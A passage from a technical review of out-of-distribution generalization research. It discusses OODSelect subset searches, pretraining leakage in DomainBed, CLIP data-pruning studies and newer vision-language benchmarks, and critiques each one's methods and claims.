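Each extra point of ID accuracy comes with a gain of 1.5 points on the larger group and a loss of one point on the smaller group. The weighted average rises by one point (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1), so the overall scores rise in a straight line with ID accuracy. Someone who saw only the last column would choose model C for every case, although C is the worst of the three on a fifth of them.

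WILDS can reveal such failures in groups labelled beforehand, such as comments that mention a religion. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen and colleagues) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for them without group labels.

### How the search works

OODSelect needs many models trained on the same data. The researcher measures each model's accuracy on held-out ID data and then runs all N models on all d OOD examples. The results form a matrix Z with a row for each model and a column for each example, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise. A vector s of zeros and ones marks the selected examples. If it selects S of them, model i's accuracy on the selection is

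$$a_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Z_{ij}\,s_j.$$

OODSelect searches for the selection of size S that minimises the correlation between ID accuracy and $a_i(s)$, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The search changes only which examples are selected, not the models or their ID accuracies.

Trying every selection is impossible with thousands of examples. OODSelect therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

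$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, a(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The second term penalises selections of the wrong size. This procedure may miss the best subset. Adding examples one at a time could also miss it, because an example's effect on the correlation depends on which others are already selected.

Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% to find subsets, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to report correlations. They repeat the search for many values of S and count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

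### Results on seven test sets

The experiment used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet, an early deep network, to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues list as a reversal. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models have little influence on it.

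| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
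| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The percentages here come from dividing the published counts. Salaudeen and colleagues give both 75% and 77% for the X-rays, and 77% is correct. They also give two correlations for the same 55,000 X-rays, −0.60 in a plot that shows 0.86 for the full set, and −0.46 in their detailed results. The difference equals the stated uncertainty of 0.14, so it isn't alarming. The reversal is moderate at this size but much stronger in smaller subsets, where the correlation is −0.83 on 50,000 X-rays and −0.98 on 5,000. On 1,000 camera-trap photos from Terra Incognita, the correlation is −0.77.

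The paper describes some of the subsets as more than half of the usual test set. By these counts, only the X-ray subset is clearly that large. The CivilComments subset may be too, because the published results go straight from a size of 25,000 to 50,000, where the correlation is back to 0.98, and the reversal could end anywhere between the two.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outlying models don't drive their findings. The rank correlations support this for five of the seven test sets. For the other two, hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so more accurate models still tend to do slightly better on those subsets. A minority of models probably produces the negative figure there. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the PACS subset may be too small and noisy to be informative.

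The results also vary erratically with subset size, which suggests the search sometimes fails. For hospital 4, the correlation is −0.91 on 1,000 patches, 0.07 on 2,500 and −0.99 on 5,000. A stronger search might therefore find larger subsets than those in the table.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the usual positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the abstract on the conference's website they write "can be". The seven results vary so much that "can be" fits them better.

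### What the size of a subset means

The correlation in the X-ray result doesn't measure how much accuracy changes from one model to the next, so it doesn't imply that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

In the opening example, suppose the smaller group has 100 cases, of which the three models classify 60, 50 and 40 correctly. If we add 400 cases that all three models get right, their scores on the combined 500 are 92%, 90% and 88%. The correlation with ID accuracy is still close to −1, but the subset is five times as large and the difference between the best and worst model shrinks from 20 points to 4. OODSelect can enlarge a subset in the same way, by adding examples on which the models hardly differ. On Camelyon17, all models score above chance on the selected patches, so even the worst classifies more than half correctly.

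*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article (Jarvis, 2026), quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75 percent refers to the X-ray subset. With a correlation of −0.46, ID accuracy explains only about a fifth of the variance in the models' transformed accuracy there, so the model with the best ID accuracy need not be the worst or even close to it. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from how many points less accurate the best ID model is than the others on that subset.

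### What the subsets contain

Among the camera-trap photos, the ones OODSelect left out resemble the training images, for example by showing a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. The ones it selected include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. This difference is consistent with a shortcut, because a model that relied on daylight scenes would do well on the photos left out and badly on those selected.

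Salaudeen and colleagues used the patient information that comes with the X-rays to compare the subset with the full test set. The task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The share without a finding is almost the same in both sets (39% and 38%), so a change in label frequencies does not explain the reversal. The share of patients in the category "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining of the lungs, rises from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differ significantly between the two sets.

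The percentages reported for the subset, 39% without any finding and 68% with a pleural condition, add up to more than 100%. Either the condition doesn't count as a finding in this task or the percentages refer to different groups of patients.

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest). A higher share of such patients in the subset doesn't establish this. A direct test would check whether the more accurate models do worse across all patients with each condition, including those OODSelect left out.

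For the photo and drawing datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models caption the images and propose differences between the selected OOD images and the training images. The proposed differences include "frost" and "motion blur" for the camera traps, which are plausible, but also "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs. The researchers describe the results as inconsistent. Because the comparison was with training images, a proposed difference may apply to the whole test domain, not just the selected subset.

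People have similar trouble with this kind of description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants 40 groups of photographs, picked out by two algorithms, on which an object-recognition model made many errors. The participants described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested these descriptions on new images that fitted them. Descriptions based on the algorithms' groups were right more often than descriptions based on random errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a group was not significantly more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently. So if a subset contains many hidden bobcats, the models still need to be tested on more images of hidden bobcats before we can conclude that they do badly on them.

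### Whether a search would find a bad subset in anything

An optimiser choosing from 70,000 examples can produce a strong correlation from pure noise. Suppose 1,000 models classify each of 70,000 images by tossing a coin, so that ID accuracy is unrelated to success on any image. By chance, success on about half of the images will correlate slightly negatively with ID accuracy, at around −0.025 on average. If the optimiser selects that half, the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images would be about −0.98, because the small negative correlations add up while the rest of the noise mostly cancels across 35,000 images.

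Testing the subset on other models exposes this, because a new set of coin-tossing models would get a correlation near zero on the same 35,000 images. Salaudeen and colleagues' most convincing control is to report their correlations on models that played no part in the selection, so chance patterns among the selection models can't explain strong reversals like the one on CivilComments. They also repeated the test with separate families of architectures, for example selecting with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. For the X-rays, the example they give, this changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

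A second control uses random subsets instead of optimised ones. Most have a clearly positive correlation, like the full test set, so a small sample alone does not cause a reversal. The control rules out little else, since random subsets would not be expected to behave like optimised ones.

The third control takes the examples that the models misclassify most often. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations near zero on these and conclude that OODSelect does not simply find difficult or mislabelled examples. For the X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00 on the hardest 1,000 examples, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. However, it falls to −0.44 on the hardest 7,500, compared with −0.98 on the 7,500 that OODSelect selects. For hospital 5, it reaches −0.51 on the hardest 500. Difficulty therefore accounts for some of the reversal.

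This control also does not rule out wrong labels. In a two-class task, a model that identifies the true class 70% of the time matches a wrong label 30% of the time, but one that is right 90% of the time matches it only 10% of the time. Mislabelled examples therefore produce a reversal for every new set of models, and they are not the hardest examples, because weak models often predict the wrong label. Different labelling habits would have the same effect. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that learned the training hospitals' rules well could lose accuracy wherever the test hospital applies another rule, even without using a shortcut.

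Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, took more care over this when they built an earlier dataset of the same kind, CIFAR-10-Neg. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only those that a fine-tuned CLIP model classified correctly, to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. They then chose the 100 images per class on which ResNet-18 networks got worse most clearly as their overall accuracy improved. When accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the 1,000 chosen images fell by nearly 20 points. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which they had not used for the selection.

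One result with OODSelect suggests that wrong labels are not the main explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks. For these models, higher ID accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected examples, and the weakest correlation was 0.62, on VLCS. If most labels in the VLCS subset were wrong, the better vision-language models should have done worse on it too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding from this that such models are robust, because the training images and the selected images may be equally new to them, or equally familiar.

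### Reversals without a shift

Even a genuine reversal with correct labels need not come from a distribution shift. Kaplun and colleagues found many images in the ordinary test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on which more accurate models do worse. One ImageNet picture labelled "Dalmatian" also shows a football. Only the better models recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to give the expected answer.

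A useful shortcut has the same effect. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier that uses the shortcut is more accurate overall when the shortcut is as reliable in the test data as in training. But the shortcut points to the wrong class for 11.5% of the examples, and on these the classifier that uses it is right only about 60% of the time, against 81.6% for the one that ignores it. A search could find these examples even though the distribution has not shifted. Running OODSelect on held-out data from the training domains would show how large a reversal to expect without a shift, but Salaudeen and colleagues do not report such a test.

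The OODSelect paper does discuss the related objection that a correlation which helps on average isn't spurious. It replies that a link such as the one between gender and occupation can hold in both training and test data and still harm the people who don't fit it. This is a good reason to examine subsets, but it changes the conclusion, because the harm would then come from how a model treats unusual cases in any domain, and a benchmark would not need a new domain to measure it.

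Memorised errors in the training labels may also contribute to these failures. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which land use was correlated with region. When they added heavy label noise and the networks memorised it, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Without the noise, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated despite the link between land use and region. The correlation was weaker but still positive when the networks did not fully fit the noisy labels. Comparing networks that memorised their training data with networks whose training stopped earlier could therefore help explain the failures on an OODSelect subset.

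### The subsets as new test sets

OODSelect uses separate sets of models to select and confirm each subset, but it doesn't split the examples in the same way. Each subset is a list of particular images or comments, and all the models that confirm it were trained on the same data. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the overlap between subsets of different sizes as evidence of consistency, but this overlap comes from repeated searches over the same examples. A stronger test would divide the OOD data in half, use one half to learn a rule for recognising the affected examples, and check whether the rule finds a reversal in the other half. A hospital would also need such a rule, because it can't use a list of X-rays from elsewhere to identify which of its own patients are at risk.

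Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets and recommend them as targets for evaluation. New methods would compete on examples chosen because earlier models with high ID accuracy did badly on them. This favours any model that makes different mistakes from the earlier ones, whether or not it avoids shortcuts. The fully fine-tuned CLIP scores 100% on CIFAR-10-Neg by design, because the dataset includes only images it classified correctly. A weak model can also look good. In the opening example, model A scores best on the difficult fifth and worst on everything else. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ask for methods that improve accuracy on both the subset and the full test set.

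## Pretrained image models: test domains that were already in the training data

Researchers first train most of the image networks in these comparisons on a much larger collection of pictures, which is called pretraining, and then on the benchmark's own images, which is called fine-tuning. DomainBed's rules keep the test domain out of fine-tuning but don't limit what the pretraining data contain.

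For years the pretraining data were usually ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures that are mostly photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from hundreds of millions of pictures and their captions on the web. One network turns a picture I into a vector f<sub>I</sub>(I), another turns a caption T into a vector f<sub>T</sub>(T), and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. CLIP can then classify pictures "zero-shot", without any fine-tuning. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the picture:

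$$\text{sim}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T) \rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

ImageNet contains very few drawings, so the sketches in PACS are nearly new to a network pretrained on it. CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common, so the same test images may be similar to many of its training images.

### Leakage from ImageNet

Even before CLIP, pretraining data included photographs, which were also used as a test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), tested how much of a DomainBed score comes from pretraining. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels and trained it with ERM in two ways. The first updated the whole network, while the second, called linear probing, updated only the last layer, so nearly everything the network used came from ImageNet.

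| Test domain | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Terra Incognita, average | 37.6 | 48.1 |

PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Training the whole network on the other three styles adds nothing when the test domain is photos, but adds 31 points when it is sketches. Of the four styles, photos are closest to ImageNet in feature space and sketches are farthest. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score on domains resembling ImageNet mostly reflects the pretrained weights.

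They recommend training from scratch or, since most of the datasets are too small for that, self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, linear probing on Office-Home scored 43.4% and full training 57.3%, so the frozen network no longer had an advantage. But MoCo-v2 was also pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, so photos are still in its training data. Linear probing may have scored lower because MoCo-v2's frozen features are harder for a single layer to use. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, linear probing reached only 11.8%, which seems to reflect weak features more than an absence of leakage.

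### What the new rankings show

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with MoCo-v2 weights and compared the averages over five datasets with the existing results. The table includes SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, and Fishr, which is designed to make training more uniform across domains.

| Method | Rank, labelled pretraining | Average (%) | Rank, MoCo-v2 | Average (%) |
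|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 72.9 | 1 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 2 | 70.9 | 3 | 67.8 |
| Fishr | 3 | 70.2 | 8 | 65.4 |
| SagNet | 4 | 70.2 | 9 | 65.2 |
| ERM | 6 | 69.6 | 6 | 65.7 |
| RSC | 7 | 69.0 | 2 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 10 | 65.8 | 5 | 65.9 |

Fishr fell five places but is only 0.3 points behind ERM. MMD rose five places, but Yu and colleagues had changed the range of its penalty weight because its training loss wouldn't fall otherwise. MMD's old average also includes the failed DomainNet runs from the 2021 DomainBed results. Yu and colleagues also changed the number of test domains and the size of the hyperparameter search, and took the old scores from other publications, so the pretraining is only one possible cause of the new ranking.

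SWAD's result is the most stable. It leads ERM by 3.3 points in both rankings, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on labelled pretraining. RSC went from 0.6 points below ERM to 2.2 above with these weights, but its lead was only 0.2 points with a vision transformer and MoCo-v3, another self-supervised method.

Yu and colleagues also trained all ten methods from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the two datasets large enough to allow it. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the old ranking and 0.58 with the MoCo-v2 ranking. They take this as evidence that self-supervised pretraining is the better substitute for training from scratch. But with ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison is only suggestive.

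Their other concern is oracle selection, which tunes on the test domain. DomainBed discourages it, but researchers can still narrow the search range beforehand to settings they know work well on the test data. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several domains, because one setting is unlikely to be the best for all of them. On three NICO++ domains, choosing the best setting for each domain separately raised accuracy by 1.26 points over ordinary validation, while choosing one setting for all three raised it by 0.72. Some decrease is guaranteed unless the same setting is best for every domain. Across four groups of domains, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%.

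These proposals have not replaced the older protocol. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tests on PACS, VLCS and three other DomainBed datasets.

### Removing the nearest neighbours

CLIP does far better than ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether this was because CLIP's training data contain close matches to the test images. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that can be used to train a version of CLIP.

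The similarity of two images can be measured by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to images in LAION-400M. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches without a close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

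This correlation alone doesn't show that the matches cause the high accuracy, since a common kind of sketch may be both easier and better represented on the web. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the matches and trained CLIP again:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million pictures, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
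3. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

After pruning, the test images are as far from the nearest training image as they are from the nearest ImageNet training image. The last row of the table shows a model trained on data pruned for six test sets together.

| Pruned for | Pictures removed | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet validation set (%) |
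|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.1 |

On the other three test sets (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, all photographs), pruning for all six changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. LAION-400M had few pictures that were closer to those photographs than ImageNet's own pictures were.

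An ImageNet-trained network with the same validation accuracy as the sketch-pruned model would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage over such a network was therefore about 36 points before pruning and 31 after. The close matches account for about 15% of this advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that similar images contribute to CLIP's robustness but don't explain most of it, and they suggest that CLIP learns more general features because its training data is large and varied.

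They also acknowledge that their pruning deletes a sketch of a dog that closely matches a test image, but leaves sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. They decided against removing the whole domain because they saw no clear way to define it. For example, a natural photograph can show a tattoo or a small drawing.

### Removing the whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers attempted it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which they tuned so that a label of "natural image" or "rendition" would be correct about 98% of the time.

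At least 7.9% of the images in the deduplicated LAION collection, about 16 million, were renditions. After the 2023 pruning for all six test sets, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or nearly 12 million. The pruning had therefore left roughly three quarters of the clearly identifiable renditions in the training data.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures of three different kinds, and tested it on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong domain:

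| Training pictures (57 million each) | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stays about the same. The middle row is a control, because the natural-only set also lacks the ambiguous pictures that make up much of the web sample. Adding renditions alone recovers all of the lost accuracy.

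The 2024 study presents this as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Close matches to individual test images have little effect on CLIP's score as long as millions of other drawings remain in the training data, while drawings as a whole have a large effect. The later result overturns the inference that CLIP's high score on ImageNet-Sketch shows generalisation to an unfamiliar style.

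Variety in the training data helps a model with an unfamiliar style, though less than training on that style does. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet. They tested every model on the same sketches and, except where noted in the table, left sketches of those classes out of the training data.

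| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3 |

Adding clipart, paintings and other styles closed a little under half of the gap between photographs alone and full exposure. Surprisingly, adding sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the others (third row). Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned to link the sketch style with the classes its training data showed as sketches, which were also among the possible answers. The fourth row supports this, since adding sketches of classes that weren't possible answers helped. So a test domain's presence in the training data doesn't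 always inflate the score. Even the varied mixtures failed on quickdraw, DomainNet's set of very rough doodles.

### Zero-shot scores on DomainBed

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested an open version of CLIP, trained on LAION-400M, on five DomainBed datasets. They compared its zero-shot accuracy with the accuracy of ERM, CLIPood and an oracle. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to the original CLIP. The oracle is a network trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain.

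| Dataset | Zero-shot (%) | ERM (%) | CLIPood (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.0 | 85.2 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| Office-Home | 85.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| VLCS | 82.4 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 87.9 |
| DomainNet | 59.5 | 50.5 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 33.2 | 39.0 | 58.5 | 92.4 |

On PACS, CLIP reaches 97.0% without any fine-tuning, 0.2 points below a network fine-tuned on all four styles. The dataset is saturated for such models, so a better method can barely raise the score. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) also found that its method's gains on PACS were marginal or had levelled off for the largest CLIP and DINOv2 models. Terra Incognita still leaves a wide gap, probably because blurred night-time photos from wildlife cameras are rare among captioned web pictures.

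Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) made CLIP worse on four of the five datasets. This may not be a fair measure of ERM, because Teterwak and colleagues used default settings instead of searching for better ones. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of what CLIP had learned.

### Splitting DomainBed by alignment

An average over these datasets could hide what the fine-tuning methods add, so Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images into two groups by alignment score. This score is the cosine similarity defined above between an image and the caption for its correct class, computed before fine-tuning. They call an image "in-pretraining" if it scores between 0.21 and 0.40, and "out-of-pretraining" if it scores between 0.15 and 0.21.

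They dropped the pictures outside this range because too many labels were wrong below 0.15, and pictures above 0.40 often contained the class name as text, which CLIP could read. The lower cutoff removed 12.4% of the images in VLCS and 7.6% in DomainNet. They trained every method on the full training domains and split only the test data. The next table includes two older methods, MIRO and MPA. MIRO keeps a network's features close to CLIP's, and MPA averages the network's weights during training.

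| Method | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Oracle | 91.0 | 75.8 |

All methods do much worse on the second group, and CLIPood's small overall lead over MIRO with MPA disappears there. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on pretrained features and fail to learn new ones from the source domains.

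CLIPood compares more favourably with zero-shot CLIP, scoring 5.7 points higher on the in-pretraining images and 9.0 points higher on the others. On PACS, it corrected 70 of CLIP's errors in the in-pretraining group and introduced 179 new ones, while in the out-of-pretraining group it corrected 62 and introduced 15. Fine-tuning does improve results on the poorly aligned images, though they remain far below the oracle's.

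### Exposure or difficulty

The alignment score can't establish that one group was in the pretraining data and the other wasn't, although the groups' names suggest this. A low score means that CLIP gave the picture and its correct caption dissimilar vectors. This can happen because similar pictures were missing from the pretraining data, because their captions were poor, or because the picture is hard. Teterwak and colleagues say they make no assumption about how alignment arose and treat the score as a measure of how well CLIP learned an example.

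They also measure exposure more directly, by the similarity of each test image to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. This separates the results much less. Average accuracy is about 76% for the more similar images and 70% for the less similar ones, and on VLCS the less similar group does slightly better. They also found exact copies of PACS images in LAION-400M. CLIP may learn little about a class from a copy with an unhelpful caption, so the weak effect of similarity doesn't rule out leakage, but it does mean the two groups are not simply "seen" and "unseen".

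Several details suggest that low scores reflect difficulty. In most of the datasets, objects are smaller in pictures with low scores. Poorly aligned car pictures in VLCS often show historical architecture, and the car presumably takes up little of the frame. In PACS and VLCS, the class "person" dominates the out-of-pretraining group, although pictures of people are probably common on the web. A caption naming a person's job or clothes would do little to align the picture with "a photo of a person". The threshold of 0.21 also depends on difficulty, because Teterwak and colleagues set it where the accuracy of one of the tested methods began to rise.

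The oracle gives a rough idea of how much difficulty matters. It has trained on the test domain, so unfamiliarity with the domain should no longer lower its score, but it still scores 15.2 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images. That is more than half of CLIPood's 27.6-point difference. Without Terra Incognita, the differences are 16.4 points for the oracle and 23.6 for CLIPood, a ratio of about 70%. Some of the oracle's difference may come from wrong labels just above the 0.15 cut-off.

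Results for other networks don't settle the matter. DINOv2, pretrained on images without captions, scored 97.1% and 85.0% on the two PACS groups, close to CLIP with the same fine-tuning, even though the groups were defined using another model's captions. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar web data, but it would also appear if the images in the lower-scoring group were hard for any network. A network trained from scratch could help to separate the two explanations, since it has no pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues trained one but report only its scores on the unsplit datasets, which average 28.0%. It scored 36.3% on PACS, which has too few images for training from scratch, as Yu and colleagues had warned.

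Other papers use difficulty as a proxy for shift more openly. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts its datasets into three levels of domain shift by CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. By this rule, a dataset of familiar objects that are hard to classify only because they are tiny would count as a large shift.

### Harder tests from 2025 and 2026

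One response is to create images that are unlikely to exist on the web. Li and colleagues built LAION-C by applying six artificial distortions, at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. One distortion rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with image patches ("stickers"), and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines.

They support the claim of novelty partly by the low accuracy of existing models, although they had set the distortion strengths so that people or a standard vision transformer would fall to chance at the highest level. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the images are new. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. They trained a large CLIP-based network on 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions:

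| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Training on the vertical lines removes most of the errors, so they were hard largely because they were unfamiliar. With stickers, a third of the answers are still wrong after training, which suggests that the patches often hide the object. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models were about level with the best people on three distortions and far ahead on the other three, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. These models can therefore cope with some strange images, but their results on bent-line photographs are weak evidence of how well they would handle images from a new hospital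 or camera.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and evaluates it on 33 other realistic datasets. It scores each dataset by how far its images and class names are from ImageNet's. The combined score had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for class names alone and −0.10 for images alone, so much of the measured difficulty comes from new classes rather than a new visual style.

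The researchers also tried to make CLIP forget the DomainNet styles by training it until a classifier couldn't tell its features for DomainNet images from those for random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, while a control model with the same further training but no forgetting scored 57.2%. The forgetting was only partial, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by about three points. Fine-tuning this model on ImageNet with MIRO gave 74.1% accuracy on ImageNet but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R, down from 52.7% before fine-tuning. Staying close to the pretrained features seems to help less when those features no longer suit the test domain.

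The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, scored 62.2% on ImageNet-R, against 52.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But CLIP-DCA had also trained on 595,000 captioned pictures. When ordinary fine-tuning included those pictures, it scored 57.5%, which cut CLIP-DCA's lead from 9.6 points to 4.7. CLIP-DCA also trained on generated images in 512 styles, so it may already have seen images like the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R.

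Other papers add to the usual datasets. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) adds a benchmark sampled from ImageNet data because the older ones have too few classes and images to test CLIP properly. More classes make the task harder, but they don't make the images less familiar to CLIP. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) tests CLIP on 49 domains from eight datasets, including PACS, DomainNet and two medical collections. The medical images are more likely than cartoons to be unfamiliar to CLIP, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company has not released CLIP's training images.

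## Vision-language and time-series models: what counts as new when training data are vast or undisclosed

Outsiders rarely know what the largest models were trained on, so they can't check directly whether a test set is OOD for those models. Researchers who pruned or split image test sets by exposure could at least search LAION-400M in place of CLIP's own training images. GPT-4o and Gemini have no such substitute, so benchmark builders need another criterion for what counts as new. One paper from 2026 relies on how other models respond to an image, and another relies on when the data were created.

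### Objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 overlook

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. It is unrelated to OoD-Bench. Its images come from four existing datasets with labelled objects. COCO and LVIS contain everyday photographs, but LVIS has much finer categories. Cityscapes and nuScenes contain street scenes.

The benchmark labels each pair of an image and a category, so a living room photo in which annotators marked both a sofa and a book can be ID for "sofa" and OOD for "book". CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, each score how well the category's name fits the image. A model flags the pair as OOD if its score is below 0.05 or if another category's name fits better. Pairs that both models flag are called OOD-H (hard), and pairs that only one flags are called OOD-S (simple). People then check a sample.

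The argument for using these scores comes from the way such models learn. With ideal training, the score of caption c for image x is

$$f^*(x,c) = \tau \log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x),$$

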